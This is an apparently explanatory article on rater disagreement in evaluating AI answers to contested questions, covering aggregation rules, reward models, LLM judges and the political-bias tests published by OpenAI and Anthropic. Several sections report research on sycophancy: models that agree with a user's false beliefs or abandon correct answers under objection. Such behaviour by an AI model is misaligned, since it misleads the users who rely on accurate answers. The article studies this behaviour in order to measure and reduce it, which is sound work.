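Raters may also understand the question on the form differently from one another. Suppose someone who is unsure whether to end a pregnancy asks a chatbot for advice. One answer is full of facts but cold, and the other is kind but says little. Five of ten raters take "helpful" to mean informative and give the factual answer a 5 and the kind one a 1. The other five take it to mean supportive and reverse the scores.

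These scores have the same pattern as the gun control example, and alpha is again −0.06. But all ten people may hold the same view of abortion and agree about which answer is more informative and which is kinder.

*Measurement invariance* means that a question has the same meaning for every group that answers it. Asking raters whether an answer is "helpful" does not meet this condition here. The simplest test is to replace that question with separate ones about information and support. If the raters differed only in how they read "helpful", their disagreement should disappear.

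When a form asks several questions about each answer, researchers can also test for invariance statistically. They treat a score on one question as

$$x = \tau_g + \lambda_g \eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the quality the questions are meant to measure, $\lambda_g$ is how strongly this question reflects that quality for group *g*, $\tau_g$ is the group's starting level on the question, and $\varepsilon$ is error. Invariance requires $\tau$ and $\lambda$ to be the same in every group. Researchers fit the model once with shared values and once with separate ones for each group. If the second version fits clearly better, a difference between the groups' average scores may reflect the question more than the answers. The test needs at least one question that everyone understands the same way, because otherwise there is no common scale for comparing the others.

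Raters can interpret the same guidelines differently. In *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), raters in many languages labelled polarizing posts under standardized guidelines. Cultural and political context still influenced how they interpreted the guidelines, especially in languages where raters agreed less. Some terms may have no direct equivalent in those languages.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, provide the closest evidence for ratings of AI answers. They asked 33 graduate students to judge the "quality" of answers to 720 prompts and deliberately left the word undefined. Each student scored answers one at a time and, on another occasion, chose between the same answers in pairs. Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was similar in both formats, at 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for paired choices.

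However, raters disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. The items with the largest disagreements in each format overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.11 to 0.15 expected by chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats measure substantially different things. Part of the mismatch could be rater error, because only two people judged each item and they would make mistakes on different items each time. Still, few items were divisive in both formats, so ambiguity in the items can't explain most of the disagreement.

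### Different values

Differing values are the most likely explanation when raters understand the question and answer the same way, give the same scores when asked again, and still disagree with each other. Researchers can test this by recording each rater's position on the issue separately and checking whether the higher scores switch from one group to the other when the answer changes sides, as they did in PARETO.

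Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) warn in *Are we chasing ghosts?* that pooling ratings from different items can hide such a crossover, because the opposite effects cancel out.

They instead measure each item's polarization with a score that is 0 when ratings have a single peak and 1 when they have two equal peaks with nothing between them. Each gun control answer would score 1, and an answer that everyone rated 3 would score 0. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 would also score 0, even though the raters would disagree a great deal. Unlike alpha, the measure therefore distinguishes two opposing camps from general scatter.

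Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos test whether a particular group accounts for the polarization by comparing polarization within that group with polarization within random groups of the same size. They estimate that 20 raters per item are enough for reasonably reliable results, but many datasets have only three to five.

### Which raters disagree, and about what

Much of the earlier research examined which social groups rate text differently. Ivey and colleagues report that *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) showed that conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Xu and Jurgens add that raters' racial attitudes correlated with their toxicity judgements, including those of African American English.

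Most posts in that dataset have about six ratings. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected far more per item for DICES (2023), a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety. One part has 350 conversations with 123 ratings each, and the other has 990 with about 73 each.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos reanalysed both datasets, using only the ratings about racism from DICES. They found statistically significant links between polarization and gender in the 2022 data, and between polarization and race in both parts of DICES. The DICES effects were small, between −0.13 and 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The formula for these scores contradicts the researchers' explanation of what a negative score means, so the results are better evidence that groups differ than of how they differ.

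Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms, the dataset of harm scores from the previous section, to study how raters' traits interact with the kind of harm. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 safety prompts, from harmless to clearly dangerous, and chose mostly from the middle of that range, where they expected people to disagree. The raters scored every selected prompt and answered questionnaires about their background, values, moral views and empathy. The scale ran from a question about the weather in Seattle to a request for help with trafficking children, and raters used their own values to place everything in between.

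Scores varied most for prompts of intermediate to high harm. One divisive prompt asked which tools the academic literature most often documents in self-harm cases.

Features of the prompts explained about 27 percent of the variation in harm scores. Raters' traits explained 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when combinations of traits were included. These percentages are shares of all the variation in the data, much of which exists because the researchers chose prompts of very different harmfulness. Traits would account for a larger share of the disagreement about any one prompt. People with more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

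Traits also affected which harms raters took most seriously. Raters who leaned towards authority and power over universal concern for others reacted more strongly to sexual content but less strongly to unfairness and harm to children. The effect of a threat to children on the score also varied with raters' race, sexual orientation and political affiliation. In the rating equation, the weights $w_{ik}$ differed between groups. Each of these effects was small, and Li and colleagues describe the value dimensions as only weakly interpretable. Because participants judged requests, not answers, the results are more informative about which topics raters accept than about how they rate quality.

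### Labels for election posts

Ideology can also matter more for some labels than for others. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 34 Americans label 1,000 social media posts about the 2024 US presidential election, with about three people reading each post. The raters decided separately whether a post contained speculation, hate speech, conspiracy claims, sensationalism or satire.

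The researchers measured the association between a rater's ideology and each label with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.27 for speculation, 0.17 for hate speech and 0.06 for conspiracy claims. Raters further to the right were somewhat more likely to label posts as hate speech. The left-right pattern was less clear for speculation, because centrists used that label most often and the trend across the spectrum was very weak.

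Only six of the raters were conservative, so one or two people with unusual habits could have produced much of the pattern. The significance tests used about 3,000 labelling decisions from only 34 people, which makes chance results look more reliable than they are. The raters also judged posts, not AI answers. The study is therefore more useful as a warning that the association can differ from label to label than as a measurement of its size.

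Alpha can also be low when raters nearly always agree. In the same data, pairs of raters agreed about satire 92 percent of the time, yet alpha was only 0.11. Very few posts were satirical, so raters who nearly always ticked "no" would agree about 91 percent of the time by chance. Alpha compares the observed disagreement, 8 percent, with the 9 percent expected by chance, and 1 − 8/9 is 0.11. A dataset in which few AI answers break a rule will have the same problem.

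### How little demographics predict

A difference between groups' averages doesn't mean that group membership predicts an individual's ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans. The ratings came from five datasets, including part of DICES, and covered the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment of texts.

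The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text. A second received the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an identification number for the rater.

When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, their demographics improved its predictions a little and their identification numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using identification numbers alone. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, demographics made almost no difference.

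The small gain for familiar raters came mainly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the dataset, so the combination in effect identified the individual. Knowing a profile that many raters shared brought no consistent benefit, so the gain had little to do with demographics as such.

Li and colleagues likewise found that a person's own ratings help predict how they will rate other prompts. When they gave 100 of a person's harm scores to GPT-4.1 as examples, its predictions of that person's other scores were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average. When they used the panel's average scores as examples instead, the error was about 25 points.

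Researchers don't fully agree on how useful demographics are. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which demographics predicted ratings better than identification numbers did, and suggest that the dataset and model may matter. Xu and Jurgens note that the effects of identity depend on the task and are stronger for socially charged subjects than for tasks like judging whether two words are similar.

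Values may still have a large effect on ratings, since the four characteristics in *Beyond Demographics* did not include political views or positions on particular issues. In PARETO, which grouped people by their position on the issue, switching the side an answer took changed approval by 0.27. Two women of the same age, race and education can hold opposite views on abortion, so an evaluator who wants to know whether raters agree with an answer's stance should ask them about the issue rather than infer their views from demographics.

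### Rules for combining ratings

An evaluator who needs a single result has to combine the ratings, and on contested topics the winner can depend on which rule they use. The table adds a third answer about gun control, which all ten raters give a 3. It compares the original panel with a panel of eight supporters and two opponents. The majority rule counts how many raters gave an answer at least a 4.

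| Rule | Panel | For stricter laws | Against stricter laws | Middling answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 and 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 8 and 2 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Majority | 5 and 5 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Majority | 8 and 2 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Scores by group (supporters, opponents) | Either | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Lowest group's score | Either | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With the even panel, all three answers have the same mean, and neither one-sided answer gets a majority. With the uneven panel, the mean and the majority both favour the answer for stricter laws, although nobody has changed their mind. One advantage of the mean over the majority is that it accounts for how strongly people feel.

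Majority voting works well when there is a correct label and raters make independent mistakes. Wang and colleagues used it for the election posts and cite research showing that errors fall rapidly as more people vote. For example, if each rater is right 70 percent of the time, the majority vote is right 84 percent of the time with five raters and 92 percent with eleven.

When raters disagree about values, adding more of them only makes the result match the population's views more closely. Suppose 55 percent of the public supports stricter gun laws. A random panel of 101 people would have a majority of supporters about 84 percent of the time, and a panel of 1,001 would have one about 99.9 percent of the time. If everyone voted for the answer that took their own side, the larger panel would be more likely to prefer the answer for stricter laws, but it would be no better at judging how well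 that answer was written.

Reporting scores by group avoids this problem and is the only rule in the table that shows the conflict. But it doesn't pick a winner, and it requires enough raters from each group. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, five ratings per item were enough to recover a minority's labels with 92 percent accuracy when the minority made up 30 percent of the raters. When it made up 10 percent, reaching the same accuracy took more than 15 ratings per item.

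Ranking answers by the lowest group's score does pick a winner, and it protects a small group from being outvoted. In the example it selects the middling answer, which also has the highest equal approval of the three. But the rule would still prefer that answer to one that supporters scored 5 and opponents 2, even though half the panel would strongly approve of the second answer and the other half would score it only one point lower than the first. The rule also gives every group a veto, so an accurate answer about vaccines would lose if one group marked it down because of a false belief.

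The lowest group average is also sensitive to chance. Suppose every group would give an answer an average of 3 if enough people rated it, but each group's measured average has a standard error of 0.3. The expected lowest average would then be about 2.83 with two groups and about 2.54 with ten. An evaluator could make an answer look worse just by dividing the panel into more groups.

### Keeping the disagreement or reaching a verdict

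For decades, most methods for combining labels treated disagreement as error. Xu and Jurgens trace this approach to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates a single true label for each item along with each rater's error rate. In 2015, Aroyo and Welty questioned whether every item has a single true label. A later movement called *perspectivism* argues that datasets should preserve different points of view instead of reducing them to one label.

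One argument for keeping the disagreement is that nobody can recover the individual ratings from an average. Another is that a minority may be right about something the majority missed. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos give the example of coded hate speech, which members of the targeted group may recognize while most other raters see nothing wrong. The two groups may share the same values and disagree only because the smaller one knows more.

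One argument against keeping every rating is that evaluations are used to make decisions. A company choosing which of two models to release as its default has to pick one even when raters disagree, and the people affected can only challenge the choice properly if they know what rule the company followed. Another argument is that some ratings are careless. In the politeness experiment by Ivey and colleagues, a model trained on cleaned-up labels for each group predicted people's ratings better than one trained on all the individual ratings.

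Recording disagreement doesn't settle how much weight each group's ratings should get. Xu and Jurgens point out that most fairness evaluations in this field measure how results differ between groups without establishing what a fair result would be.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes deciding according to the task whether to remove disagreement or keep it. Researchers should treat disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, and remove it by correcting mistakes or improving the instructions. They should record and analyse disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences, because it is a signal. Separating the two is difficult on contested topics because a single set of ratings usually contains both.

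The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one mainly concerns what to record and the other how to decide. An evaluator can publish every rating, along with each rater's position on the issue, and still use one rule to choose a winner. The evaluator has to fix that rule before the scores come in, because anyone who could choose it afterwards could also choose the winner. With eight supporters of stricter gun laws and two opponents, for example, choosing by the mean selects the answer for stricter laws, while choosing by the lowest group's score selects the middling one.

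## What models and automatic judges learn from these ratings

Training a reward model also combines the judgments of raters who disagree. The formula used to fit the model already contains a rule for combining them, so the company doesn't have to choose one.

### From choices to a score

A reward model gives every answer a score, *r*. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena also uses for its ranking, but here the scores belong to single answers instead of whole AI models. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

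$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Each predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, the best-fitting gap (A's score minus B's) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when raters are evenly split.

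Suppose answer A argues for stricter gun laws and answer B argues against them. Sixty percent of the raters support stricter laws and prefer A with probability 0.8. The other 40 percent oppose them and prefer A with probability 0.2. The probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers A is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

| Raters | Probability of preferring A | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters (60%) | 0.80 | +1.39 |
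| Opponents (40%) | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Everyone together | 0.56 | +0.24 |

The reward model learns a weak preference for A that neither group holds, with a gap of 0.24. It would learn the same gap from a panel of people who were all nearly indifferent. If 60 percent of the raters were opponents, it would learn a gap of −0.24.

The next stage of training can turn this weak preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe an idealized version in which training changes the probability of each answer *y* to a prompt *x* according to

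$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If a model initially writes A and B equally often, a gap of 0.24 raises A's share to 56 percent when $\beta$ is 1, 77 percent when it is 5 and 92 percent when it is 10. Opponents of stricter laws, who would have picked B four times out of five, would then get A more than nine times out of ten.

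Some developers have the model write several candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Only the order of the scores matters, so a small gap has the same effect as a large one. If the model argues for stricter laws half the time, and those answers always score slightly higher than the rest, the best of eight will argue for stricter laws 99.6 percent of the time.

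Real models can also write balanced answers, which had higher average approval than one-sided ones in PARETO. A reward model trained on such ratings might therefore favour balance, unless a large majority of the raters were on one side.

### How agreement with raters becomes agreement with users

The reward model in this example would favour A whoever was asking. Sycophancy, by contrast, is a model's tendency to side with its user. A sycophantic model would argue for stricter gun laws when talking to a supporter and against them when talking to an opponent. A reward model can learn to give sycophantic answers higher scores if prompts reveal users' views and raters prefer answers that match those views.

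Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that support the user's belief. Raters may favour these answers on the user's behalf, even if they don't share the belief. They may also happen to share the user's belief and favour answers that match their own, which is the effect of stance agreement.

The second reason should matter most when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, as on Arena. Suppose supporters and opponents of stricter gun laws rate only answers to their own prompts, and their positions are clear from the prompts. With the probabilities above, both sides prefer the answer that agrees with the prompt 80 percent of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.39 in favour of agreeing with the user. If an evenly split panel rates answers to other people's prompts, it prefers the agreeing answer half the time and the gap is zero.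 Shapira and colleagues conjectured that having raters write their own prompts is linked to sycophancy, but did not test it.

### Agreement in human ratings

The best-known early evidence is Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though truthfulness also helped. The effect of matching beliefs was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

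Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers made the test deliberately tough by picking each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score.

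A larger analysis from Meta had more mixed results. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

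| Claims made by users | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human ratings teach models to flatter. On Arena, however, the preference was well above average for contested moral claims, as we would expect if raters favor answers that match their own views.

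A modest preference can matter once training amplifies it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Arena. If the answers differed only in agreeableness, a reward model would learn a gap of about 0.36 between them, about 1.5 times the gap in the gun-law example. But the answers also differed in other ways, and the researchers did not train a model on these choices.

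The comparison also complicates the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, because Community Alignment's raters started their own conversations too but showed almost no preference for agreement. They may have had little chance to show one, since the two answers agreed with them equally in 70 percent of pairs.

### What happens in training

Shapira and colleagues show how the effect of training depends on the model's existing behaviour. If a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability *p* before training, light training changes that probability by approximately

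$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where the last term is the difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. A model that agrees half the time is therefore about 13 times as sensitive to a biased reward as one that agrees 2 percent of the time.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still get a lower average score than corrections, because lopsided results count for more. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine out of ten corrections with probability 0.6 but beats the tenth with probability only 0.01. The average score gap, in log-odds, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

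To measure the gap in practice, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N made agreement more common as the number of candidates grew, and on the rest it made agreement less common.

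Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. They did not test the penalty, which requires a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with the user. Someone must also decide which beliefs are false, so it is unclear how the penalty would apply when a user says that abortion is wrong.

Sycophancy may have causes other than ratings that favour agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with public training data. They gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 32 percent of the time afterwards.

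The training pairs did not generally favor answers that agreed with the user. Among preferred answers, 5.9 percent endorsed the user's stance, compared with 6.4 percent of rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6 percent of the time.

The cause seems to have been which models wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. A model trained on those pairs alone gave in 35 percent of the time, and reversing the labels reduced this to 0.6 percent. The trained model apparently picked up a trait of the large model that was hardly visible in any single answer.

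No human rated these pairs, so the experiment doesn't contradict the evidence about human raters. It does mean that a chatbot's sycophancy doesn't prove its raters rewarded agreement. Sycophancy can also increase after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, 14 models wrongly agreed with users 7 percentage points more often on average.

### Language models as judges

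Developers often replace human raters with an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. A chatbot that answers political questions neutrally may not judge answers to them neutrally.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on about 900 questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas and political disputes. When answering, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable, and they often called controversial questions debatable. The same models then judged pairs of short answers, one for each side, and could declare a tie. All five were less neutral when judging pairs than when answering. Neutrality fell less when the models scored each answer separately from 0 to 10.

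A judge may prefer one answer because it is better argued rather than because of the side it takes. Some of the results support this explanation. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the arguments with just "yes" or "no", the judge gave both very low scores and showed little preference. But the judges also had recurring leanings. On citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented parents, for example, they relied on constitutional precedent, which favours one side.

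Automatic judges also agree less with human raters when the raters disagree with one another. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness with those of individual raters. Disagreement among the raters was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with any one of them. The raters' gender, race and education mattered little, and the groups that models agreed with most varied between datasets.

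Part of this result is arithmetic, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. A model can agree with up to 90 percent of people when they split 90 to 10 on whether a comment is toxic, but with only half when they split evenly. Brown and colleagues had no data on the raters' political views, so their reassuring result about demographics doesn't show that models represent both sides of an issue equally well.

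*Artificial Hivemind* avoids the arithmetic problem by comparing models' scores with the average of 25 human ratings for each answer. Scores from reward models and LLM judges still correlated less closely with the human scores when people disagreed about the answers or when the answers were of similar quality. Some of the drop is probably statistical, since answers that divide people tend to have middling averages, and a narrow range of scores weakens correlation. The prompts were open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and were not specifically political.

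### What judges notice and what they value

Two judges can disagree because they perceive different things in an answer (the features $x_{jk}$ in the rating equation) or because they value the same things differently (the weights $w_{ik}$). Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separated these causes by having 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers. The judges picked an overall winner and decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail.

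Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which of two answers about home workouts was better. All 19 rated the same answer as more specific, and every judge with a consistent verdict on insight rated the other as more insightful. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern in 21 selected cases, agreeing on 92.8 percent of attributes but only 57.6 percent of winners.

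Agreement is high on average but weaker on some important attributes. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2 percent of the time. The figures also leave out many of the uncertain cases, because they include only comparisons in which a judge gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The weights were stable for any one judge but differed between judges. One of Google's Gemma models, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer who chooses an LLM judge therefore also chooses how these attributes are weighted, usually without seeing the weights.

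Developers can change those priorities. When the researchers kept the attribute judgments and fitted new weights to reference labels, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent. But if the reference labels come from people who favor answers that match their own views, the new weights may reproduce that preference.

Written criteria make a judge's priorities visible, but they can have unintended effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on 20 such rubrics and on rubrics for the opposite values. Copies trained on the original values wrongly agreed with users 39.9 percent of the time,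 compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposite values. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

### The companies' tests of even-handedness

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in which a language model grades answers against written criteria. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's test appeared while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

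Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in a pair make similar requests from opposing political positions, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three criteria:

- even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence for both sides;
- whether a response acknowledges opposing perspectives;
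- whether the model refuses.

Even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Acknowledging the other side was much less common, and Opus 4.1 had the highest rate at 46 percent.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A GPT-5 model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checked whether an answer dismissed or amplified the user's view, expressed the model's own opinion, covered one side selectively or refused without good reason. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 percent lower than their predecessors, whose worst score was 0.138. Charged liberal prompts produced the most bias. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity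 also scored above zero.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1 percent of responses were political, for example, 0.01 percent of all responses would equal 1 percent of the political ones.

These tests apply the same criteria to every response and remove the individual rater's opinion, so a supporter of gun control can't raise a score because the answer agrees with them. Grading is also more consistent. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent.

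The companies still had to choose the criteria, and their choices differ. A model that enthusiastically echoes whatever its user believes could score high for even-handedness on Anthropic's test if it argued equally well for liberals and conservatives. OpenAI's test would penalize the same model for amplifying the user's view.

The same definitions also influence training. Anthropic rewards Claude for traits such as discussing politics without revealing whether it is conservative or liberal, then uses a Claude model to grade the results. OpenAI based its reference answers on its Model Spec. A high score shows that a model behaves as its developer intended, but people on either side may not consider that behavior fair.

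The grader's own political lean can also remain. If a grader consistently overrated liberal arguments by a small amount, it would rate a pair as even-handed when the conservative response was stronger by that amount. A second grader with the same lean would agree, so 92 percent agreement can't rule out a shared lean.

Graders can also interpret the same criterion differently. When GPT-5 regraded responses to 250 of Anthropic's prompts, its even-handedness results differed most from Sonnet 4.5's on Llama 4's responses. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them, though polite and neutral, didn't do what the user had asked.

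Harrison reported that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in earlier models. A model can have such a slant and still score high for even-handedness, because it can write equally good essays for both parties when asked but lean to one side when a user asks a neutral question.

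## How to separate opinion from quality in an evaluation

A company may want to know how well its chatbot writes about gun control, without giving the chatbot credit for agreeing with the raters. PARETO's approval scores can't isolate the quality of the writing, because approval can properly include a person's opinion. The company can separate quality from opinion by recording raters' opinions in advance, randomly assigning each rater an answer for or against stricter gun laws, and asking specific questions about the answer's quality.

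### Asking for opinions first

The company starts with a survey question about each rater's position on the issue. For PARETO, Stray and colleagues compared three of the ways pollsters have asked Americans about guns. They based their own question on the most common one, which pollsters used in 39 surveys between 1993 and 2024, and asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. An evaluator who uses a common question can compare the panel with the public. A follow-up question about how strongly raters hold their view helps distinguish committed raters from those who barely lean one way.

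The survey needs to ask separately whether raters accept chatbots discussing guns, because people on both sides of the gun debate may want chatbots to stay out of it. It could ask about explaining current gun laws, setting out each side's arguments, and arguing for one side when a user requests it, since someone might accept the first two and reject the third.

Asking raters for their own views just before they rate an answer, as Stray and colleagues did, may make agreement affect their ratings more. Asking afterwards is worse, because the answer may have changed their minds. Suppose some opponents of stricter laws read an answer in favour, like it and then describe themselves as supporters. The remaining opponents would be the ones who liked it least, so agreement would seem to affect ratings more than it did.

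The company can avoid both problems by asking raters for their views about a week earlier, in a survey that also covers other issues. A few people will still end up in the wrong group, which makes *b* look smaller. If a share *m* of each group belongs to the other side, the measured *b* is (1 − 2*m*) times the true *b*. With 10 percent in the wrong group, the measured *b* is 80 percent of the true value.

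An early survey also lets the company invite equal numbers of supporters and opponents. An 80–20 panel would need about 56 percent more people than an even one to compare the two sides with the same precision. Recruiting by position on gun control is more direct than recruiting by self-described ideology, as Stray and colleagues did, because most of their participants held a mix of conservative and liberal positions. They also had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. Balanced recruitment doesn't make any individual less biased, and the company would have to reweight the scores before making claims about the public.

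### Answers that differ only in their side

Next, the company needs pairs of answers that differ only in the side they take. The most reliable method is to give both answers the same facts but different value judgments. For example, both could begin by explaining that a waiting period delays people who are planning violence as well as people who want protection. One would conclude that preventing some violence justifies the delay, and the other that it doesn't justify leaving people unprotected. PARETO's one-sided answers were less closely matched because Stray and colleagues used the same template for both sides but different arguments.

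Matching answers is difficult when the evidence favours one side. If good studies showed that waiting periods prevent suicides, an honest answer against them would have to admit this, while an answer in favour could lead with it. Leaving it out would make the opposing answer misleading. Either way, a gap in scores would partly reflect the evidence. Lord and colleagues avoided this problem in their death penalty experiment by inventing the studies, but raters can't meaningfully judge the accuracy of invented facts, and the company would have to tell them afterwards that the studies were invented. For a question such as whether vaccines cause autism, no honest matched pair is possible, and the company should have experts check the answers instead.

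A single pair isn't enough, because one clumsy phrase could produce the whole result. The company should write pairs for many user questions and have a few people from each side check them before the study begins.

Each rater then scores one answer about guns, chosen at random, and two answers on uncontested subjects such as bicycle repair. Everyone gets the same two uncontested answers, so the company can use those scores to estimate each rater's leniency, $a_i$. Including them also makes the purpose of the study less obvious.

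### Separate questions and the halo effect

The form asks how far the rater agrees with each of these statements:

- The factual claims in this answer are correct.
- The answer treats people who disagree with it fairly.
- The answer covers the most important considerations.
- The answer is clearly written.
- I agree with the position this answer takes.

Raters should be able to choose "can't tell" for accuracy, since many won't have time to check the claims. The last statement gives them somewhere to record their opinion, so they have less reason to express it through the other scores.

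Raters who are asked about several qualities separately may still let their judgement of one affect the others. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. This is the *halo effect*, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines as the influence of an overall impression on judgements of individual qualities. It may also explain why raters in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues marked irrelevant answers as factually wrong.

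Recent tests on LLM judges give mixed evidence about whether separating the questions helps. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 2,377 student essays. When a model scored several qualities at once, the scores reflected a common impression, known as a halo effect. Asking about each quality in a separate request halved this effect. A first comparison suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as trained human raters, but a closer comparison using the same scoring scheme found no credible excess.

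In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), separating the criteria had little average effect on how well 12 judges matched human preferences. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, separation made every judge worse. This is compatible with Sunkavalli's result, because Sunkavalli measured how closely the scores for different qualities moved together, while *PRIMEAPE* compared verdicts with people's preferences. If those preferences also contain a halo effect, a judge with less of it may match them less well.

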